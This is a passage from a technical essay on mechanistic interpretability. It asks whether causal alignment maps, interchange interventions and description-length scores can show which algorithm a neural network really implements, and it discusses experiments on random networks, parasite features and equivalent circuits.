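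Geiger and colleagues conclude that the theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's and that it plausibly applies to every causal account of implementation that philosophers had proposed. Chalmers's one remaining defence is his stipulation that each part must be a distinct physical region, though he mentions alternatives. The coordinates of an alignment map are not regions, since V's coordinate in the example depends on both hidden units. But a strict requirement of separate regions would also reject the match between the three-gate circuit and the network trained on the paired-objects task, because that match appeared only after a rotation.

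The requirement also would not guarantee a single answer. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

### Limiting the maps

The most direct reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Much interpretability research allows only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason is that each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the units before it, so later parts of a network can easily use whatever a linear map can extract.

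The copying network shows that this limit can work. If φ is linear, exchanging V changes h1 by an amount that depends linearly on the difference between source and base. With (0, 0) as the base, the algorithm predicts an output of 1 for the sources (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each must raise h1 by more than one half. The source (1, 1) then raises h1 by the sum of these amounts, which is more than 1, and the network outputs 1. But V is 0 for that source, so the algorithm predicts 0. Therefore no linear map can match the detour to this network, whereas an algorithm that copies x1 needs no recoding.

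This argument depends on the hidden layer being followed by only a single threshold. In a deeper network, nonlinear layers after the intervention could perform some of the computation that a linear map cannot.

Allowing only linear maps can also hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. They know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. That makes linear maps a reasonable choice for such models, but researchers who have mostly looked for linear structure would probably find mostly linear structure.

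Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network really uses, while sufficiently flexible maps can match any algorithm, and there is no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. A test that assumes linear encoding can't show that the encoding is linear. The same problem came up earlier with probes, small models that researchers train to read a variable from a network's hidden states. A complex probe may learn to compute the variable itself, and researchers never agreed on a limit to probe complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding.

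Others would allow only "natural" maps. The code in which (2, 1) stands for (1, 21) looks unnatural, as does Putnam's "s1, s3, s5 or s7". Chalmers doesn't use this objection against Putnam because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. For interpretability research, a convention would be enough, provided that everyone states which maps they allowed. But the convention still has to define "natural", for instance by limiting the length of the map's description.

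### Asking what the network represents

Another reply is that a network computes V only if some state in the network represents V, and that a map alone cannot show that one does. Geiger and colleagues list three criteria for representation: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

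V's coordinate in the copying network appears to meet these criteria. It carries information about whether the inputs differ. Exchanging its value changes the output as the algorithm predicts, which looks like use. Setting it to the wrong value produces a wrong output, which looks like misrepresentation. So the criteria do not exclude the detour if we test them only with interventions through the same map.

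A stricter test of whether the network uses V would follow the network's own connections. The hidden unit h2 has no connection to the output, and without h2 the network cannot determine whether the inputs differ. So the network cannot be using V, whatever happens when we exchange V's coordinate. This seems right, but it depends on treating h1 and h2 as the network's real parts, which again restricts the maps. It also depends on a missing connection, and in most trained networks nearly every unit has some influence on the output.

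Perfect matches raise a problem about representation. Suppose a network for the paired-objects task treats one pair of different objects as if they were the same. The three-gate circuit then fits it imperfectly. A modified circuit with the error built into one of its gates fits perfectly, but if we judge the network by that circuit, it has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues observe that we can describe the case as an error only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate circuit. An account of representation would therefore have to explain why the circuit that fits best is sometimes not the best explanation.

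### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and are willing to leave that class unrestricted, in which case a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. But they hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

Geiger and colleagues have a reason for keeping such a permissive notion. With a perfect match, we can answer every what-if question about the algorithm, as the interventionist account of explanation requires. We can also change one variable without disturbing the others. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network with any algorithm we like.

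The copying network shows that this control can be real even when the algorithm adds nothing to it. To exchange V, we first had to work out the desired output and find a hidden state that produces it. Anyone who can do that can make the network output whatever they want without the algorithm.

An explanation, on their view, has to do more than match the behaviour we have observed. We observe only a sample of what a system does, and we usually want to know what it will do on new inputs or after further training. The tasks we care about are also open-ended, so we can't list every case. If the map's coordinates are unrelated to how the system works, we have little reason to expect the match to hold in new cases.

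New inputs can distinguish explanations that previously looked equivalent. The pairwise and crosswise circuits agree on all sixteen binary inputs, but they can disagree when the objects are shapes or arrows. Given a diamond, another diamond, an up arrow and a down arrow, the pairwise circuit outputs 0 because the first pair matches and the second does not. The crosswise circuit compares each diamond with an arrow and outputs 1 because both comparisons show a difference.

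We can test the detour by retraining only the output unit of the copying network to report whether x1 and x2 differ. If the network already computed V, this should be easy, because V is the answer. But the output unit applies a threshold to a weighted sum of h1 and h2, and no choice of weights and threshold can compute whether two bits differ. So the detour leads us to expect the wrong thing about what the network can learn, even though it passed every interchange intervention.

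Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence that causal explanations can predict behaviour in practice. Huang and colleagues (2025) located causal variables in language models and used them to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira. However, Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their success supports limiting the maps as much as it supports judging explanations by their predictions.

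Geiger and colleagues concede that for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they can hardly imagine asking for more than a causal match. This will not satisfy someone who thinks the detour is false of the copying network even if nobody ever retrains it or gives it a new input. Predictions on new inputs also cannot show whether a network uses bubble sort or merge sort, because both give the same result on every list. A case for one over the other would have to rest on how the network learns, or on interventions through maps that researchers have independent reason to trust.

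## Experiments that test whether a fitted explanation is real

The theorem guarantees that a suitable alignment map exists, but in practice researchers find their maps by training. To test how good a match a trained map can produce by itself, they can fit one to a network that cannot be using the algorithm, such as one whose weights are still random. If the match is still good, it is due to the map.

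### Matching circuits to a random network

Sutter and colleagues started with the paired-objects task. Each object was a list of four numbers, so the network took sixteen numbers as input. It had three hidden layers of sixteen units each, and after training it gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. They tried to match it to three algorithms:

- The pairwise circuit has a variable for each of its two comparisons.
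- The left-equality algorithm has a variable for the first comparison only and does the rest in one step.
- The first-object algorithm has a variable that copies the first object, and it computes the answer from this copy and the other three objects in one step.

The experiments also compared three types of alignment map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and a search picks the units that best represent each variable. The linear map rotates the layer's coordinates, as in distributed alignment search. The nonlinear map is a reversible network, meaning its input can be recomputed exactly from its output. With more layers or units, it can recode the layer in more complicated ways. Each map was trained on 1.28 million interchange interventions and scored on 10,000 others.

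Where a variable appeared to be located depended on the type of map. With linear maps, the pairwise and left-equality algorithms matched the third hidden layer much less well than the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network compares the objects early and no longer keeps the results separate by the third layer. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms matched every layer almost perfectly.

Sutter and colleagues then tested networks with random weights, which have not learned to compare anything. With the most complex map, more than 80% of interchange interventions in the first hidden layer gave the output that the pairwise circuit predicts, compared with about half for guessing on a yes-or-no task. Simpler maps did worse on the random network but gradually caught up as the network learned the task.

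### Choosing the right name

In the second task, language models complete a sentence that introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then continues "Kristi gave it to". The model should choose "Juana" rather than "Kristi". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many points in its training, including the start. The two smaller models never learned the task.

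| Model | Chooses the right name? | Match with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| All four sizes, random weights | No | Perfect or nearly perfect |
| 31M and 70M, fully trained | No | Worse than with random weights |
| 160M and 410M, fully trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |

A language model with random weights has not learned English, so it cannot be computing who gave what to whom. Oddly, training made the small models harder to match. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models all end up pointing in similar directions late in training, which would make it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

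The map builds the hidden state that the network continues from, so a network can pass the test even if it can't do the task. A trained map can learn to choose a state that produces the desired output, as we did by hand for the copying network.

Using the same input as both base and source would expose it, because the network then gives its usual answer. A network that usually gets the name wrong will get it wrong here too, so no map can give such a network a perfect score on every possible pair of inputs. The scores in the table must therefore come from test sets that rarely pair an input with itself. This is also why the theorem has to assume that the network solves the task.

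As the 410M model trained, simpler maps became enough to match it. The model began to choose the right name only around training step 3,000, but a reversible network with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. A four-layer network did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. With one or two layers, the match became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

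So the linear score roughly increased with the model's ability, while the eight-layer score was unrelated to it. This favours linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues find the argument intuitive, but they say they cannot formalise it. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may learn part of the task.

### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

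The first-object algorithm matched the trained equality network no better than chance, scoring near 50% with all three types of map.

Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to find the first object in the hidden layers. The layers do seem to contain it, since no two of the 1.28 million random inputs they checked shared a hidden state. The reversible network got more than 99% of its training interventions right when it was trained on only 1,000, but when it was trained on the full 1.28 million, it never got above 55%, even on its training interventions.

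They also measured how close together the hidden states lie. In the first hidden layer, the closest two states with the same output were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest two with different outputs were 0.024 apart. In the third layer, these distances were about 0.0003 and 0.09. Among the raw inputs, the closest two with different outputs are only twice as far apart as the closest two with the same output. The network has apparently pushed together the inputs it treats alike, so the details of the first object remain only as tiny differences that a map would have to magnify. This fits their finding that the first-object algorithm did match to some extent during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, before the match faded.

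Geiger, Harding and Icard instead blame the difficulty of finding the interventions in the proof. On both readings, a perfect map exists and training did not find it, but they suggest different expectations about how a larger map would perform. The success with 1,000 interventions doesn't show which reading is right, because memorizing a thousand cases is much easier than finding a map that works on new inputs.

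Even if Geiger, Harding and Icard are right, the difficulty of training is unreliable protection against trivial explanations. It ruled out the first-object algorithm for a trained network but allowed the pairwise circuit to match a random network. The result also depends on how long researchers train the map. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the random 31M language model, its error hardly changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the algorithm did not match.

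### How a linear map can invent a feature

Allowing only linear maps ruled out the detour in the copying network, but this restriction is not enough in general. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how a linear map can make a network appear to use a feature that plays no part in its computation.

The trick needs two directions in the space of hidden states. A discriminating direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. A steering direction changes the output, for instance from "is" to "are", when we push the hidden state along it. The two directions may be unrelated in the network's own computation. A parasite feature arises when the map links them, so that it detects the property along the discriminating direction and pushes the output along the steering direction.

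Their main example is a false rule of English, according to which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Take a language model that handles verbs correctly, and add one unit, g, that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The new unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Let n be the position along the direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so suppose that n = −1 for both. Now use the linear map

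φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

and treat the first coordinate as the variable for gender.

1. The base is "the man". Its hidden state is (−1, −1), and its code is (−1, 0).
2. The source is "the woman". Its hidden state is (1, −1), and its code is (1, −2).
3. Copy the first coordinate from the source. The base's code becomes (1, 0).
4. Undo the recoding by adding the first coordinate to the second. The hidden state is now (1, 1), and the model outputs "are".

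The map changed n from −1 to 1 while undoing its own recoding. The unit g had no effect, even though the model's verb appears to depend on the subject's gender.

Every exchange of one coordinate through a linear map has the form

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w,

where r is the direction along which the map reads and w the direction along which it writes. In the example, r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). With a rotation, r and w have to be the same direction. A rotation that reads and writes at 45 degrees between g and n would move the man's hidden state only half as far, to (0, 0), which is on the boundary between the two verbs. A general linear map can read in one direction, write in another, and amplify the difference along the way.

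Sutter and colleagues prove that this works whenever the hidden states are well enough separated. Suppose the map moves the state by k along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminating direction. Then k has to meet two conditions:

- k × (smallest difference between the classes) > the longest push needed to change an output
- k × (largest difference within a class) < the shortest push that changes an output

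A suitable k exists if the classes are far apart and each is tightly clustered. Rotations can also find parasite features, but only when the classes are already far enough apart, because rotations cannot amplify differences.

The proof has a gap, because it counts an exchange between two inputs of the same class as correct whenever the output stays the same. This is right only if the network already gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The model in the example outputs "the woman is", whereas the false rule requires "are", so the model's ordinary outputs are enough to reject the rule. A parasite feature is therefore a serious problem only when the algorithm gets the ordinary outputs right.

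### Verbs and sums in real models

Real language models have no inert unit for gender, but they have directions that separate sentences by gender and others that control verbs. To look for parasite features, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state and then applies a linear map to just two of its coordinates. They exchanged the first of these two coordinates.

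For the false rule about verbs, Sutter and colleagues fitted these maps to a Pythia model with a billion parameters on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on another 50. The score is the logarithm of how much an exchange raises the odds of the verb that the rule predicts. Rotations had some effect, and the more flexible maps had a stronger one. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best scores were 2.83 for the flexible maps and 2.03 for rotations, but in GPT-2 Medium they were 2.46 and 2.53, so the extra flexibility did not help there. Sutter and colleagues mention that rotations may already be finding parasite features in GPT-2 but leave the question open.

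Their other task, two-digit addition, could easily mislead researchers. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, does it with more than 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the sum is above 9, and adds the carry to the tens. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the 0 from the second, the algorithm predicts 81. An earlier benchmark study had failed to find the carry with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps found something that behaved like it, with high accuracy.

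Three checks suggest that this was a parasite feature. In the first, the researchers moved hidden states throughout the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When the researchers did the same for a real rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces its own verb.

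Next, they removed both coordinates from the hidden state. The model's accuracy on sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needs them. When they removed two random directions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The drop from removing the coordinates is tiny but a little larger than chance would explain, and Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane.

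Finally, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, although a carry should change it by 10. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Using a carry to add 7, for example, makes no arithmetical sense, so the maps are too flexible for the original success to be evidence of a carry. The change of 10 could still be real, because a map could produce the other changes by taking information about a genuine carry and attaching it to an unrelated direction. The model might also represent the carry in some nonlinear way.

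Some researchers would object to calling such features spurious. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar "interpretability illusion", in which a map links a direction that the rest of the network ignores to one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that interventions may legitimately use directions that the network ignores. Sutter and colleagues instead emphasize that the network treats the two directions as unrelated. They admit that this is hard to define, but offer two signs of it: the directions concern unrelated facts, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one has no effect on the boundary set by the other. Either sign seems sufficient in the verb example, but there is more room for disagreement about a feature that makes sense, like the carry.

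### Fifteen circuits for one function

A good match also tells us less if many other algorithms match equally well. The four-input function with one-bit objects shows how quickly the alternatives multiply. We can build it from three equality gates in fifteen ways:

| Arrangement | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two pairs, then compare the results | eq(eq(A1, A2), eq(A3, A4)) | 3 |
| Compare one pair, then bring in the other inputs one at a time | eq(eq(eq(A1, A2), A3), A4) | 12 |

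There are three ways to divide four inputs into two pairs. The other arrangement has six possible first pairs and two orders for the remaining inputs.

All fifteen circuits compute the same function. If every input is 1, every gate gives 1. Changing one input flips the gate it enters, which flips the next gate, and so on to the output. So every circuit outputs 1 when the number of zeros is even and 0 when it is odd. With eight inputs and seven gates, there are 135,135 such circuits.

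Interchange interventions can narrow the list of candidate circuits. Exchanging a gate's value flips the output exactly when the gate has different values on the base and the source, so gates that compute different things behave differently. If we find eq(A1, A2) in a network using a map we trust, we are left with the pairwise circuit and the two circuits that compare A1 with A2 and then bring in A3 and A4 one at a time. If we also find eq(A3, A4), only the pairwise circuit remains.

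How many of the fifteen match also depends on the network. The hand-built network matches only the pairwise circuit, whatever map we use, because its first hidden layer has lost information that the other fourteen need. A network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions for all fifteen would match all of them if we allowed every map. (The networks in the equality experiment do not have this ambiguity in their task, because comparing the first object with the third is a different question when objects are lists of four numbers.)

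Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks trained on logic functions. They kept the networks small enough to list every possible explanation. Some researchers isolate a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what it computes, while others start from an algorithm and search the network for it. Neither approach gave a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

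An algorithm can therefore have several possible locations in a network. In the hand-built network, we can use a nonlinear map to locate the two comparisons in the second hidden layer as well as the first, because the second layer's state still determines whether each pair matches. Saying that the network "compares the pairs" doesn't specify which layer we mean.

Exhaustive lists of explanations are possible only for tiny networks. They prove that several explanations can pass the same tests, but we can't infer from them how many would pass in a large language model. The number could be higher because a larger model has more parts that an explanation could be matched to, or lower because a more varied task rules out more algorithms.

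### Comparing interpretations without choosing one

If the tests cannot single out one interpretation, researchers may still be able to tell whether two networks share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva propose this as a more modest goal. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that has one also has the other.

The researchers test whether two models share an interpretation without writing one down. They first make variants of each model by altering parts that lie outside its circuit for the task, assuming that this leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can turn the hidden states of one variant into those of another. If the two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be as close to variants of the second as to other variants of the first.

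In each of n rounds, the method makes two comparisons, one starting from each model. Let s be the number of times that the variant of the same model is at least as close as the variant of the other model. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models are indistinguishable, this happens in about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If it happens every time, s = 2n and the score is 0.

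Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task where they knew the answers. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. All 600 networks compute nearly the same function, so the method detects differences in how they compute it that black-box queries could not.

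They also applied it to the name task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to a larger one. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their hidden states dissimilar even if they used the same algorithm. The experiment with known programs is more convincing on this point because its networks differed in architecture even when they shared a program.

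Trivial explanations are also a problem for equivalence. If we allow every alignment map, then under the theorem's assumptions every network that solves a task has every interpretation of it, and all those interpretations are equivalent. The method gives more interesting answers because it compares hidden states with linear maps only. Somebody has to find the circuit before using the method, because it requires a list of which parts of the model lie outside the circuit. The method can show whether two networks are likely to use the same circuit, but not which of the fifteen circuits a network uses.

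### Controls for a fitted map

These results suggest controls to run before trusting a high score. The simplest is to fit the same type of map to the same network with random weights. On the name task, the eight-layer map does as well on the random 410M model as on the trained one, so its nearly perfect score is no evidence that the trained model keeps track of who gave the object. The linear map does much better on the trained model, which is at least some evidence that it does. But a random network may be too strict a baseline, since the two smallest Pythia models were easier to match before training than after.

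Another control replaces the variable with random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced it for probes, and Arora and colleagues later applied it to interventions. For the four-input function f, we could give each of the sixteen inputs x a random bit k(x) and use the algorithm

V = k(x);
output = eq(V, eq(k(x), f(x))).

The random bit cancels out, so the output is right on every input, but there is no reason to expect a network to compute V. If a map matches this algorithm about as well as it matches the pairwise circuit, the pairwise circuit's score reflects the map's flexibility. Making a carry add 7 works similarly, except that the arbitrary part is the carry's effect on the output.

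Testing the network without any intervention also helps, because it shows whether the network can do the task. This test would rule out the random language models and the false rule about verbs. The carry explanation passes it, because Llama is good at addition. If a network is right some of the time, and its interchange-intervention accuracy is higher than its ordinary accuracy, part of the answer may be coming from the map.

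The last control is to test the map on new inputs, and the result depends on how much they differ from the training data. Sutter and colleagues got their high scores on the name task with interventions that were not used in training. The score was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The map had probably learned which hidden states produce which names, which doesn't help with new names. Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalization should count in judging whether an algorithm really describes a network.

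But a spurious feature can generalize too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews, such as one calling a meal excellent and pleasant, and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment, which should not affect it. They then tested the map on reviews in which every noun and adjective was new, with "breakfast" and "concert" instead of words like "meal" and "movie". Exchanging the topic still raised the odds of the intended answer over the other one about 37-fold.

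## How description length scores an explanation

These controls can expose a map that is too flexible, but unlike description length, they don't measure how much detail an explanation uses to achieve its match.

### A two-part code

Suppose a sender knows every output of a function and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender first transmits an explanation, which the receiver uses to predict each output. The sender then transmits corrections for the predictions that are wrong. The total length of this two-part code is

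L(data) = L(explanation) + L(data given the explanation).

Statisticians call minimising this sum the minimum description length principle, and they use it to choose between models of noisy data. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it shortens the corrections by more bits than are needed to write it down.

Some trivial explanations save nothing under this rule. A function of n binary inputs has 2^n outputs of one bit each. An empty explanation predicts none of them, so the corrections take 2^n bits. A lookup table needs no corrections but takes 2^n bits itself. The two-variable model, in which the input causes the output, is an empty explanation if only its diagram is given and a lookup table if its mechanism is written out row by row.

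The network can also be its own explanation, with its weights as the first part and no corrections. The hand-built network for the paired-objects task has 36 weights, which take 288 bits at 8 bits each, compared with 16 bits for the table. In larger models, the weights are shorter than the table. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, whereas the table for 28-by-28 images takes 2^784 bits. These weights compress the network's behaviour very well, but nobody would learn much from reading them. A useful explanation should be shorter than both the weights and the table.

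An explanation doesn't have to match the network exactly. Suppose a network with 20 binary inputs computes a simple function except on 100 scattered combinations of input values. Identifying each combination takes 20 bits, so listing the exceptions separately takes about 2,000 bits. Building them into the explanation makes sense only if it adds fewer than that, for instance because the exceptions follow a simple rule. Comparing description lengths therefore gives one way to decide, which exact matching did not, when a simple circuit with a few errors is a better explanation than a complicated circuit that reproduces the network's mistakes.

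### Counting bits for the equality function

The four-input function extends to n inputs if we keep adding equality gates, n − 1 in all. The following bit counts are our own. There are 16 possible gates with two binary inputs, so naming a gate's type takes 4 bits. Each gate also has to name two wires. The circuit has n input wires and n − 1 gate outputs, so naming a wire takes log2(2n − 1) bits, rounded up. If we call this number w, the circuit takes

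(n − 1)(4 + 2w) bits.

| Inputs | Table (bits) | Bits per wire name | Circuit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 4 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6 | 304 |

The table doubles in length with each new input, while the circuit gains only one gate and an occasional extra bit per wire name. With four inputs, the table is shorter and so is the better explanation by this measure. The circuit becomes shorter at six inputs, and at twenty it is more than 3,000 times shorter. A different code would slightly change the number of inputs at which this happens. If the receiver already knew that every gate was an equality gate, the circuit and the table would be the same length at five inputs.

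### Different mechanisms with the same score

The circuit has a shorter description at twenty inputs because the function has a regular structure, whether or not the network uses that structure. When the data consist only of inputs and outputs, compression selects a function and a short way to compute it, but the network may compute it differently. All fifteen three-gate circuits for the four-input function take 30 bits, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

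A tie at least shows that the evidence is insufficient, but the score can also clearly favour the wrong explanation. In the earlier example, a network copies x1 to its output, and another algorithm reaches the same output by a detour through V. Copying takes fewer bits to describe than the detour's two gates, so the score correctly favours copying. But it would favour copying by the same margin for a network that really did take the detour, because both networks have the same outputs.

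The data therefore have to include something about the network's internal workings. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, suggest appending the internal states to the output and treating the result as one longer output. An explanation then has to reproduce the states too. But recording a state doesn't show whether the network uses it. The gender unit in the parasite example would add to the data even though it affects nothing.

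Results of interventions do carry this information. In the hand-built network, we can take each of the 256 combinations of base and source, replace the base's h1 and h2 with the source's, and record the output. The pairwise circuit predicts all 256 results if h1 and h2 stand for eq(A1, A2). If they stand for the crosswise circuit's eq(A1, A3), half of the predictions are wrong, which is no better than guessing, so the corrections take about 256 bits. The two circuits tied at 30 bits each without these results, but with them the totals are 30 and about 286 bits, not counting the map.

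### The cost of the map

The map is part of the explanation, so the first part of the code has to include it. The map for the hand-built network is short because one bit per unit is enough to assign the first hidden layer's four units to B1 or B2, and a brief rule turns each pair of units into a value.

Counting the map's bits also penalises the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, though less than we might expect. The map for the copying network assigned each of twelve mixed codes to a hidden state that gives the output the detour predicts. A single formula generated all twelve assignments, so we don't have to list them one by one, which would put the results we want to explain into the map and compress nothing. We need only the detour algorithm, a numbering of the inputs, and a rule for combining two numbers. The map then takes about as many bits as a second copy of the algorithm plus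 a fixed amount, however many interventions there are. Copying x1 is still the shorter explanation, but the difference in length doesn't grow as we add data.

The comparison is also unfair if each explanation comes with its own interventions. The detour's map puts the network into states we chose to make the detour succeed. Researchers should therefore choose the interventions first, then test how well each candidate explanation predicts their results.

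### A score for components and their wiring

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a score that allows for both interventions and maps. They treat a model as a wiring diagram together with the function each component computes. An interpretation describes each component in terms people understand. Components that compute the same function must get the same description.

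This condition still allows empty descriptions. For example, "a mathematical function" correctly describes every component, but Gauderis and colleagues regard that description as trivial. They therefore require that someone could rebuild each component's function from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. The researcher chooses the cases on which the error is measured, and if these include interventions, the requirement becomes a test of causal faithfulness.

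Instead of minimising the sum of the two parts, Gauderis and colleagues fix the largest acceptable error and look for the shortest explanation that meets it. They can separate the parts in this way because a network's weights are known exactly, unlike the source of noisy data. The length of an explanation in human terms depends on the reader, however, so they replace it with an upper limit made of two costs:

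- The representation cost is the number of bits for the wiring diagram and for each component's function.
- The interpretation cost is the number of bits it takes to describe how those functions translate into human terms.

The shortest description of an explanation should need no more bits than the diagram, the functions and the translation together, because the explanation can be worked out from them. A complicated alignment map would increase the bits needed for interpretation. Breaking a model into simpler components is therefore an improvement only if it reduces the bits needed for representation by more than it increases those needed for interpretation.

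Gauderis and colleagues use a small linear classifier as an example, with 64 input features and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Representation cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared component feeds the animal and colour heads | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
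| The shared component feeds only the animal head | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 80 bits. If the colour head's output did not depend on the shared signal, removing them loses nothing and separates two mechanisms that looked entangled.

These totals leave out the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues argue only that separating the heads doesn't raise it, which is plausible here but doesn't show how to count it in other cases. The example also uses no interventions, so it illustrates only half of the proposed score.

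In this example, the shortest diagram also omits values that a researcher may have wanted to understand. In the last diagram, the path to the animal outputs has two linear steps. The first turns 32 features into four intermediate values, and the second turns those into two outputs. Together they use 136 weights. We can multiply them into one step with 64 weights that computes the same function, apart from rounding. The whole diagram then has seven boxes and wires and 128 weights, so by our count its description length is 1,136 bits. This is the shortest of the four diagrams, but it no longer contains the intermediate values.

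Gauderis and colleagues' strict definition of a refinement excludes this merger because a refinement must preserve the function of every original component. The looser condition they suggest for practical use compares only the functions of the whole models. It would allow the merger, so compression can delete a mechanism as easily as reveal one.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression always improves the score if the code never gives a shorter description to a model that is harder to interpret. Description length and difficulty of interpretation then fall together, so the result follows almost immediately. Finding such a code is difficult. They suggest giving shorter codes to models that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical, and they present the link between these properties and human understanding as a belief that could be false.

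### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, described a related score in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The score is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits.

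In our own, larger version of the detour, a circuit has 20 inputs and uses the same two gates, so its output always equals x1. Without an explanation, we might treat each output as a coin flip. Agreement with x1 on all 1,048,576 input combinations then has a surprise of 1,048,576 bits.

The explanation is that both gates test for a difference, the first gate reads x1, and the gates share their other input. If all 16 gate types are equally likely, each gate's type has a surprise of 4 bits. If each wire is equally likely to come from any of the 20 inputs, each of the two facts about wires has a surprise of about 4.3 bits. The whole explanation comes to about 17 bits and leaves nothing surprising unexplained.

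With the two-part code for outputs, we look for a short description of the function, whereas in surprise accounting we take the circuit as given and try to explain why it behaves as it does. The explanation refers to the circuit's gates and wires, so a circuit that connected x1 directly to the output would need a different explanation. The score therefore depends on the mechanism, even when two circuits behave the same way. It also depends on what we initially treat as random. For a large network, we would have to estimate how likely a behaviour is given only some facts about the weights, which is much harder than counting gates.

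### Most functions have no short description

All of these scores depend on the function being compressible, and most functions aren't. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows this with a standard counting argument. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 descriptions of at most k bits (one of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on), and each describes at most one function.

Now let N = 2^n be the length of the table. There are 2^N functions, but at most 2^(N−c+1) − 1 of them have a description at least c bits shorter than N. So the share of functions that we can shorten by c bits or more is less than

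1 / 2^(c−1).

Whatever code we use, fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table. The circuit for the 20-input equality function is more than a million bits shorter than the function's table, and only a tiny fraction of functions can be compressed that much.

Trained networks, however, are not random draws from all possible functions. A network's weights already describe its function in far fewer bits than a table of inputs and outputs would take. Training also selects functions that fit data with regularities, such as grammar or the shapes of objects. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables, and that deep networks of moderate size can approximate such a function. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network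 is organised in this way, or that its pieces mean anything to a person.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the structure function

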